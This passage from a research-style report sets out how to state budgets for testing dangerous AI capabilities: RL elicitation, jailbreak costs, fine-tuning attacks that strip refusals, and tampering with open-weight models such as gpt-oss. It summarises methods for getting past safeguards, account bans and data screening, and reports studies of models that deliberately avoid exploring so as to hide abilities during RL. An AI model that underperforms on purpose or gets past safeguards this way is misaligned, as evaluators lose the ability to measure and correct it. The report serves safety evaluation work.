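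Another remedy is to begin with easier tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this can take a model beyond what its original version could do. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a large study of RL methods, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that the choice and order of tasks mainly changed how efficiently a run used compute and had little effect on final performance. Both could be right if the order of tasks matters most when success on the hard ones starts near zero.

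A trainer can also fine-tune the model on demonstrations before starting RL. If this raises p from 0.001 to 0.05, the number of tasks with at least one success in the first pass rises from 16 to 560. But the trainer then needs good demonstrations, which RL was supposed to make unnecessary.

Changing the prompt can raise the starting rate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forced a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to begin every answer with the word "Alright". Its success rate on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL. Testers should therefore choose a good prompt before they measure p or start training.

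### RL with thirteen trained parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters. The trained model solved 91% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 83% when the same number of parameters was trained with supervised fine-tuning.

The gain is either 15 points or less than 4, depending on the baseline. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, while its results table gives 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation. The table also covers harder tests, again with the other team's baseline. The average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the parameters.

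Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs so little capacity because its signal is sparse and clean. A demonstration pushes the model to reproduce every detail of the text, relevant or not, while a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and much less if nearly every attempt fails. If the success rate p stays at 0.2, the 16,000 grades in the worked example carry at most about 11,600 bits, compared with about 180 bits if p stays at 0.001. RL with such grades can select among behaviours that a model already produces, but it supplies missing facts very slowly.

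Each run on the grade-school problems still used 90,000 rollouts (7,500 tasks, four rollouts per task and three passes). The researchers tried seven learning rates and averaged three runs for each, so finding the best rate for a given number of trained parameters took up to 1.9 million rollouts.

The result may also depend on the model and the subject. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method, training as few as one parameter, to calculate guarantees about how a trained model will perform on new problems.

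### Does RL add ability or sharpen it?

If RL only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, testers could estimate what RL would achieve by sampling the original model many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is roughly how RL works. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RL did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

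Some successes of this kind could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rare successes. For 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the original model had solved, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

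*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion. It follows individual problems through training and finds that the model becomes able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but loses the ability to solve others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even though the model has learned to solve new ones. Restricting the training updates to the hardest group of problems raised the 256-attempt score on difficult tests above the original model's.

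Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of number. After training, a 1-billion-parameter model improved from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They conclude that the model had the knowledge before training, because its 256-attempt score was already so high. But that score rose with training, whereas Yue and colleagues saw it fall, and a starting score of 94.5% leaves little room for new ability to appear.

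Zhang and colleagues let the original model write each answer but substituted the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. RL seems to have changed a small number of token choices that redirect the whole answer. Simply exaggerating the original model's preferences did not reproduce the gain on the competition problems, so "sharpening" is too simple a description of what RL did, even if the trained model has learned few new facts.

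Part of the dispute comes from treating 256 failures as proof that a model can't solve a problem. If the probability of success on each attempt, p, is 0.001, the chance of 256 failures in a row is 77%. A problem that seems to become solvable after RL may therefore have had a small chance of success before it. A budget definition doesn't have to settle this, because it can include both p and the resources needed to raise it. Testers can start with 256 attempts at each task, which takes little compute, but a lack of successes doesn't rule out a gain from RL. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much larger RL runs would change their result.

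### How results grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours studying how results improve as RL runs get longer. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of new problems that a model solved after training with compute C:

*R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [ 1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B ]*

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run with four times C_mid gets 80% of the possible gain, and one with 19 times C_mid gets 95%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the rest.

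This lets testers estimate what a larger budget would achieve without using it. But the researchers usually fitted their curves only to results after about 1,500 processor-hours, because including earlier results made the fits less stable. The small runs described above used far less compute than that, so extrapolating from a small test is risky. The curve also applies only to one model and one set of training tasks.

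Different training recipes have different performance ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Yue and colleagues found only small differences between six RL algorithms, but in much smaller experiments. If a model stops improving, a better recipe might improve it further even if more compute with the old one does not.

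An RL budget that is too small to elicit an ability from one model may be enough for a larger one. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger sparse model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute.

RL can also use a substantial share of a developer's compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 processor-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A modification budget of 1% of pre-training compute would not have covered that run. At the H100 price used above, 100,000 hours would cost about $274,000.

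### Models that avoid exploring

RL can reinforce only what a model tries. If a model systematically avoids good attempts, its success rate stays near zero and the run looks like a failure, even if the model can do the task. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way on tests that included biology and programming. Some of these models did not improve under RL, although the researchers had confirmed that they had the ability. Greenblatt's password-locked models had mostly recovered under RL, but they imitated a weaker model rather than strategically avoiding good answers.

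A model's avoidance of successes weakens a negative result more than an ordinary low success rate does. Sampling the model hundreds of times before training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the avoidance also lowers the success rate in those samples. A flat training curve could mean that the ability is absent, that successes are too rare, that the grader is poor or that the model is avoiding successes.

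Supervised fine-tuning provides a separate check because it doesn't rely on the model's own attempts. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, training on good examples quickly restored the hidden performance. On a programming test, selected answers from a smaller model were enough to restore it. But testers may have no such examples for a dangerous ability that nobody has demonstrated, and in that case they would most want to rely on RL.

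It is unclear how often this happens without deliberate training. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about how they are being trained, but did not show that such models can sustain this suppression through a real RL run. Monitoring software could distinguish the underperforming models from less capable ones, though the researchers expect subtler cases to be harder to detect.

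A developer can create a similar obstacle on purpose. The defence by Feng and colleagues trains a model to give nearly identical answers to harmful requests, which leaves RL few differences to reward. A failed RL attack on such a model shows that the defence works against RL, but it is weak evidence about whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

### How to state an RL budget

An RL budget needs at least six entries:

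*RL budget = (tasks, rollouts per task, tokens per rollout, grader quality, environment-building hours, starting success rate)*

The number of rollouts per task should include every pass through the tasks, including passes in failed runs. Grader quality means how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The other entries are hard to interpret without the starting success rate, although it isn't a resource an actor uses up. Testers should report it with the prompt and the number of attempts used to measure it. They should also name the model and the RL recipe.

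Two of the experiments would have these entries:

| Entry | Wang and colleagues, one problem | Morris and colleagues, 13 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 7,500 |
| Rollouts per task | About 1.9 million | 12 in each run |
| Tokens per rollout | At most 3,072 | At most 4,096 |
| Grader | Compares the final answer with a reference | Compares the final answer with a reference |
| Environment-building hours | None | None |
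| Starting success rate | 6.3% on the training problem | 76% or 88% on similar problems |

For a test of a dangerous ability, an entry might specify 1,000 tasks, 16 rollouts per task, up to 10,000 tokens per rollout, a grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers, and 200 hours spent building environments. It might add that the model succeeded in at least 5% of attempts on each of 600 tasks and in none of 256 attempts on each of the other 400. If RL then failed to raise the score on those 400, the most likely reason would be that the run produced almost no successes to learn from.

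## Prompt-only users and fine-tuning customers

People who use a model through its provider's interface can do only what the interface permits, and the provider can monitor what they do. The provider therefore sets much of their modification budget through its prices, usage limits and readiness to close accounts.

A prompt-only user who wants to get past a model's safeguards spends queries, tokens, working hours and accounts:

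*cost = (attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + (hours × wage) + (accounts lost × cost of replacing one)*

The safeguards include refusal training and filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. A bypass, usually called a jailbreak, is a way of prompting that gets past them.

### Prompting attacks on one compute axis

Most studies of bypasses report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that one query can take far more computation than another. They define computational pressure as the total FLOP that an attack uses, averaged over the harmful requests it tries:

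*pressure = average over requests of Σ FLOP(attempt)*

The sum for each request stops at the first success or the last permitted attempt. It covers the target model's answer, any helper model that writes prompts, any gradient calculation, and a judge model that decides whether the answer was harmful. The researchers plot each attack's success rate against pressure and read off the compute at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests.

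They tested three attacks on ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten attempts at each. The attack that needs the least compute puts the request into a ready-made template. Another has a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The one that needs the most compute uses the target's gradients to search for text to add to the request. It checks 128 candidates in every attempt, though each attempt would count as only one query. The next table gives the compute, in trillions of FLOP, needed to succeed on half the requests for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

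| Parameters | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Breaking the largest model by gradient search took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest, but the ratio was less than three with templates. Ten template attempts still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model.

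More training after pre-training didn't always make models harder to bypass either. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the template attack needed 52.4 trillion FLOP after supervised fine-tuning but only 25.7 trillion after the final RL stage. Within one safety-trained model, the compute needed also varied about fivefold by type of harm, from cybercrime (the least) to harassment (the most), which a single compute figure for a bypass would hide.

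These amounts of compute are so small that hardly anyone who wanted to misuse a model of this size would choose an attack based on its compute cost. At the processor speed and H100 price assumed earlier, 400 trillion FLOP takes one second and costs less than a tenth of a cent. The real gradient searches were slower, taking 3 to 10 processor-hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

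Much of the compute in the template attack also goes to the judge. A model with half a billion parameters needs about 0.25 trillion FLOP to write a 250-token answer, so nearly all of the 8.2 trillion in the table must come from the 8-billion-parameter judge. An attacker could read the answer instead of running a judge. Because the judge uses the same compute whatever the target, including it makes the attack's compute look less sensitive to the target's size than it is. The absolute figures also call for some caution, because the judge's stated input length implies about 32 trillion FLOP per verdict, more than the total reported for the attack.

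FLOP is the wrong unit for a user who pays per query, because the provider does the computing and bills by the token, so the user's cost depends on the provider's prices. This user also can't run gradient search directly on the target, because it requires the weights. An attacker can search on a small open model and try the result on the target, but when Ehghaghi and colleagues did this, it worked on only 15% of requests, and further searching on the small model eventually stopped helping. Measuring in FLOP also leaves out the risk that the provider notices the attack. It is still useful to a developer who wants to compare defences on equal terms, which is its main purpose.

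### Hours and dollars to a general bypass

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards in expert hours. Its testers look for a general bypass, which works across a range of harmful requests, not just one. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one in every system they tested. The forbidden information they obtained this way was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

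An expert took 10 minutes to find a general bypass of one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to find one for another leading system released six months later. The expert used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

That is a large improvement, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences, so a newer model may take less time to break than an older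 one.

The hours measure experts' time, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours. AISI's testers also work in partnership with the companies, so they probably don't have to worry about losing accounts.

Software can now do part of the search for bypasses. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing general bypasses against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, expert hours understate the effort, so money is a more natural unit.

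FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used money as the unit in its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that recombines known attack techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. A bypass counted as general if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber threats. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a general bypass.

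FAR.AI estimated that an attack on Grok 4.5 cost $58 if it worked in every domain and $24 if it worked only for cyber. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no general bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is less certain because it comes from a failed search with one toolkit. FAR.AI's headline figures are for a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert help increased the number of general bypasses about tenfold.

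An attacker can also choose between models. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for the task, the strong safeguards on the other models don't raise the attacker's cost. A $14,000 safeguard therefore protects only the abilities that models with weaker safeguards lack.

### Detection as a cost

Searching for a bypass takes many attempts, and any of them may lead the provider to close the account. Let s be the chance that one attempt finds a working bypass, and d the chance that it gets the account banned. If both stay constant and attempts are independent:

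*chance of success before a ban ≈ s ÷ (s + d)*

*chance with a accounts ≈ 1 − [ d ÷ (s + d) ]^a*

Each account makes an average of 1/d attempts before a ban. The next table assumes that one attempt in 1,000 finds a bypass.

| Chance of a ban per attempt | Attempts from ten accounts | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 61% |
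| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1% | 9% |

Better monitoring can protect as much as better refusals. For an attacker with one account, making detection ten times as likely cuts the chance of success from 50% to 9%, about the same as making bypasses ten times as rare. But an attacker with ten accounts regains much of that chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. Identity and payment checks make this harder, though attackers can also use stolen accounts.

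A price in dollars can mislead. If a prompt costs 2 cents, a $58 search uses 2,900 prompts and a $14,000 search uses 700,000. If the provider bans an account every 1,000 prompts, the first search would use up about three accounts and the second about 700. Most people could raise $14,000 more easily than they could replace 700 accounts.

A provider can also close a bypass after finding it. Suppose an attacker needs help for three months, each bypass takes 7 hours of expert work, and the provider closes each one after two weeks. The attacker then needs seven bypasses, which take about 49 hours. An attempt budget should therefore state how long the access has to last. Closing bypasses works only if the provider notices them, and someone who needs a single answer may get it before then.

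### Tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning

A user can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, divides a task into steps and feeds the results back. On SWE-bench, a test of software problems, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a minimal scaffold. Historically, a new model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so testers who skipped the scaffolding could underestimate a model by about a generation. The gap has narrowed in recent results, perhaps because the test has become too easy.

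Models can now do a great deal with a few hundred dollars of run-time spending. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports an AISI test in which models had to take over part of a simulated company network that had no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra's were 42.6 hours and $429.

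With a limit of $200 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded at least half the time, while at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have hit the limit before finishing. A tester using that limit could have reported a gap in ability that was partly due to GPT-6 Astra's runs costing more.

According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. But the test was easy in other ways: nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. An ordinary user would first have to bypass those safeguards, and the bypass would have to keep working for 73 million tokens while the provider could monitor the activity.

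Run-time resources belong in the budget, but as a separate entry, because a user pays for them on every task, while a change to the weights needs paying for only once. With B for the modification budget and R for the run-time allowance, the definition becomes:

*M has capability T at budget (B, R) if some m in A has c(m) ≤ B and m(M), using at most R per task, scores at least τ.*

For a prompt-only user, B covers the search for a prompt and R covers everything after that. Every test uses some value of R, just as it uses some prompt. The provider can cap the length of the reasoning and refuse to supply tools of its own. It can't easily stop a user from running a scaffold on their own computer, though it sees the prompts the scaffold sends.

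### What a fine-tuning service limits

Fine-tuning customers face further limits. The provider chooses which models they can train and can exclude its strongest ones. It can also restrict customers to supervised or RL fine-tuning, limit the number of examples, screen the data, set the price and ban certain uses in its terms.

In early 2025 these controls did little to stop fine-tuning from removing refusals. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (*Illusory Safety*, 2025) used training sets of 5,000 examples to fine-tune GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers train. Before training, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards, all three scored above 80%.

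Google didn't block harmful data before training, but OpenAI and Anthropic screened the training files. Anthropic's checks appeared to stop a method that had worked at OpenAI, but the researchers found ways past both companies' screening. They point out that a simple filter on the finished models' answers would have stopped their attacks, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones.

Those models are now several generations old. A provider can change its screening, methods or model list at any time, so results about a service go out of date much faster than results about released weights. Anyone who sets a customer budget has to take the limits from the provider's documentation as of the test date.

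Price is a weak limit on small modifications but a real one on large ones. Suppose a service charges $25 per million training tokens (an invented price). Removing refusals by training ten times on 64 examples of 1,000 tokens would cost $16. Restoring filtered knowledge with the biology attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which uses 305 million tokens, would cost about $7,600, compared with roughly $25 to $200 for a weight holder using rented processors.

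Screening also works better against large training sets. If a screen catches each harmful example with probability c, independently, and rejects the whole job when it catches one:

*chance that a job passes = (1 − c)^n*

If a screen catches each harmful example independently with probability c = 1%, a set of 64 gets through undetected about 53% of the time, and a set of 512 gets through 0.6% of the time. But real examples resemble one another, so the screen may catch all of them or none. Screening also can't help when the training data are harmless, and Hossain and colleagues found that even such data can weaken a model's refusals. The provider therefore has to test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the training file.

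### Setting the two budgets

A budget for prompt-only users needs these entries:

*prompt-only budget = (attempts, expert hours, accounts, monitoring in force, run-time allowance, period)*

The published figures suggest a starting budget for a skilled criminal. It could give one expert ten accounts under the provider's normal monitoring and 40 hours, nearly six times what AISI needed for the better-defended of its two systems. It should include at least $15,000 for automated searching, because FAR.AI's results imply that a smaller search might find nothing in the best-defended models. A further $500 per task at run time would cover the median run of either successful model in AISI's network test.

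The number of attempts in the budget should be based on the provider's monitoring. If the provider bans an account after 100 attempts on average, a criminal with ten accounts can make about 1,000. Testers who ignore bans and send 700,000 prompts learn something about the model, but they haven't tested what this criminal could do. If the provider doesn't know its own detection rate, it has no good reason to assume a small number of attempts.

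For customers, the natural budget is the service's own limits multiplied by the number of accounts that an actor can keep open. The multiplication needs some care, because a customer never receives the weights and so can't carry a partly modified model from one account to another:

*number of tries = accounts × jobs per account*

*largest single modification = limit per job × jobs that the service lets a customer chain together*

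If a provider allows 5,000 examples per job and ten jobs per account, an actor with three accounts can submit 150,000 examples in total. But any single model can be trained on at most 5,000 of them, or 50,000 if each job can continue from the one before. Extra accounts give the actor more attempts. If each separate job has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten jobs and 79% with thirty.

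Testers should send their data through the real screening and leave the output filters on. Murphy and colleagues are stricter and recommend treating a fine-tunable model as the most dangerous version of itself and testing it before any safety training. That is sensible for a provider with no reliable filters, but it overstates what a customer can get from other providers, because the customer can't switch off a filter that runs on the provider's computers.

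### If the weights leak

Both budgets assume that the weights stay with the provider. If somebody steals or leaks them, the screening, filters and bans no longer apply, so budgets for users arguably understate the risk.

The objection is correct about the total risk. Let ℓ be the chance that an actor obtains the weights within a given period:

*total chance of misuse = (1 − ℓ) × chance as a user + ℓ × chance as a weight holder*

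Suppose the actor would succeed 1% of the time as a user and 80% of the time with the weights. A 5% chance of a leak then raises the overall chance of success from 1% to about 5%. A developer who reported only the user figure would leave out the leak's contribution, which is about four-fifths of the total.

Increasing the users' budget would be a poor correction, though. With a budget large enough to represent a weight holder, the tester could remove every filter, and the test would show no difference between a provider that monitors its users well and one that doesn't monitor them at all. The larger budget would also hide the benefit of better security, which lowers ℓ, the chance of a leak, but doesn't change the results for users or weight holders. A developer that hosts its own model should report those two results and an estimate of ℓ separately.

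## Holders of the weights

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor the use of an open-weight model, and that users can easily switch off any filter the developer ships with it. The chance of a ban, d, therefore falls to zero in the earlier formula for success before a ban, s ÷ (s + d). Someone can keep trying until they find a modification that works, provided one is within their means.

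The developer can't recall the model either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. A budget for such a model has to allow for later attack methods and falling costs, because the copies stay in circulation.

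### Shared copies

Because people can share an unlocked copy, one group's budget can count for everybody:

*effective budget = the largest budget among the people who would share their modified copy*

Everyone else pays only to download and run the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the larger model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and that the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. At the H100 price used earlier, running the larger model for 100 hours would cost $274.

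The most capable actors may keep their modified models secret, but others can use a modification once any one group publishes it. If 100 groups could make a certain modification, and each has an independent 3% chance of making and publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. People have already shared many models modified to stop refusing requests, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. There is less evidence that anyone would publish a model after spending a million dollars to make it better at a dangerous task.

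### The adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the adversary they had in mind, and so gives the fullest published account of a weight holder's modification budget.

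| Part of the budget | What the study specifies |
|---|---|
| Skill | Technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong RL infrastructure |
| Data | The ability to collect material from the dangerous field |
| Compute | A high budget, for example seven figures in dollars |
| Upper limit | Unable to train a model of this level from scratch |
| Compute used in the experiments | Not reported |
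| Score that counts as dangerous | Not published |

The compute budget and the upper limit are partly in tension. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at $2.74 an hour. An adversary near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for the processors to train a substitute, so a lack of expertise, data or money for failed runs must be what prevents it. Even $2 million would buy about 35% of the original processor-hours, slightly more than the one-third share at which the EU's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider.

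The missing score matters more, because without it outsiders can see how gpt-oss compared with other models but can't check how close it came to the limit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones. The remaining one was to provide clear criteria for what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds, but it did not share them. In the notation of the budget definition, OpenAI published much of B but not τ.

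METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and the agreement required METR to submit its post for approval.

### What the training achieved

Wallace and colleagues first used further RL that rewarded compliance to reduce refusal rates to nearly zero, and the model could keep its score on a general science test. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. They note that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

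The next table compares the resulting model with human experts on four tests.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline (0% before training, because it refused) |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | Below |
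| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

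Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Removing refusals is cheap, and the released gpt-oss could already use a browser. An adversary with a few thousand dollars might therefore have obtained much of the improvement that the study's adversary could get for a million.

The cybersecurity training achieved less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, giving it a terminal and a browser. On harder challenges for professionals, its score rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. In the model card, its score is three percentage points below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Supervised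 fine-tuning and other ways of running the model added no more than four points.

The researchers also estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. A weight holder can make repeated attempts without the model's developer noticing. That many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded actor searching open-source code for flaws in private, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably alert its defenders.

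### Half the biology data

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets to about half their size before pre-training gpt-oss. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose data had not been cut this way and which did about equally well on general tests. After both models were given the same training not to refuse requests, they also did about equally well in biology. The researchers infer that halving the datasets had little effect, and that an adversary might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

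This comparison is weak evidence about stricter filtering. Half of a large collection can still contain most of its facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every document on their subject. OpenAI separately filtered out hazardous material, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting those documents back might improve the model further, but they did not try it. Casper and colleagues cite the study as a case where filtering was ineffective, but the experiment tested only the effect of halving the collection. The two models may also have differed in other ways that hid that effect.

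### Too large for a novice, too small for a state?

The High level in biology concerns help for novices, who have neither a million dollars for processors nor the skill to run RL training. OpenAI's large modification budget is still appropriate, because a novice can download a copy of the model that a more capable group has modified. The budget would be excessive only if we had good reason to think that no such group would share its work.

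That group need not intend any harm. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases the new weights. Such a company could have more money and better data than the assumed adversary, and a commercial reason to publish. The omission is serious because the most capable modifier willing to share its weights may well be a legitimate company.

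A state could also exceed the budget in expertise and classified data as well as money. But a state that can train an equivalent model gains little from gpt-oss, so the study's upper limit makes sense for it. The difficult case is an actor who can't build such a model but has much better data than OpenAI used. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools and scaffolds.

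"Worst case" is therefore too strong. The study shows what one skilled team achieved with 2025 methods, and someone with the same budget might do better. It is still much better evidence than a test of the released model, which scored zero on the threat questions only because it refused to answer them.

### Kimi K3 and other open models

Few developers report any comparable test. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025, one from each organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering, and none of the ten developers mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done work they didn't publish, and the survey stops in October 2025.

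In a more recent case, the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities on 23 July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot AI had launched the model on its own service a week earlier and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The assessment reports no fine-tuning or weight edits, so the modification budget, as this report uses the term, was zero. The run-time allowance was large, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated company network.

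| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the best |

Leaving out modification probably mattered less for cyber than it would have for biology. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so removing refusals might have added little. The gpt-oss study also found that specialised cyber training had little effect. But it tested one older model, whose failures came from general weaknesses that a newer model may have overcome, so nobody can infer from it how much Kimi K3 would gain from training.

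The assessment shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete this attack without any modification. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The network had no active defenders, so this result applies at most to weakly protected targets. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the table shows a gap in capability rather than in what ordinary users can get.

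UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary and say that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They updated the page on 12 August, after the planned release date, but it still doesn't describe any test of a modified copy. The page is useful as an early measurement of the served model, but it can't support a claim about what the model could do after a capable modifier changed its weights. Evaluators have shown with Kimi K2.5 that a basic test of a modified copy can cost less than $500.

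### What researchers recommend

Casper and colleagues recommend testing open-weight models before release under a wide range of tampering, including pruning weights, merging models and steering a model's internal activity as well as fine-tuning. They note that existing test software doesn't settle which unit to use, since one can measure an attack in tokens, steps, compute or effort.

They also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer the model through its own service, let customers fine-tune it there, and watch what they do before publishing the weights. The developer would not want to block harmful training data during this stage, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. A patient adversary could avoid being observed by waiting for the weights, but the developer would still learn what less cautious people try. The stage also has to last long enough for the developer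 to act on the results. Kimi K3's planned gap between the hosted release and the weights was eleven days, less time than OpenAI allowed for carrying out a single recommendation from its reviewers.

After release, the remaining tools only help people find out what has happened. Researchers can try to trace modified copies by comparing weights or looking for watermarks (identifying signals built into a model). But ordinary fine-tuning or merging can make some watermarks undetectable, and mapping the models on a large hosting site would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues say that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful modification sufficiently onerous.

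### Downloaders and thieves

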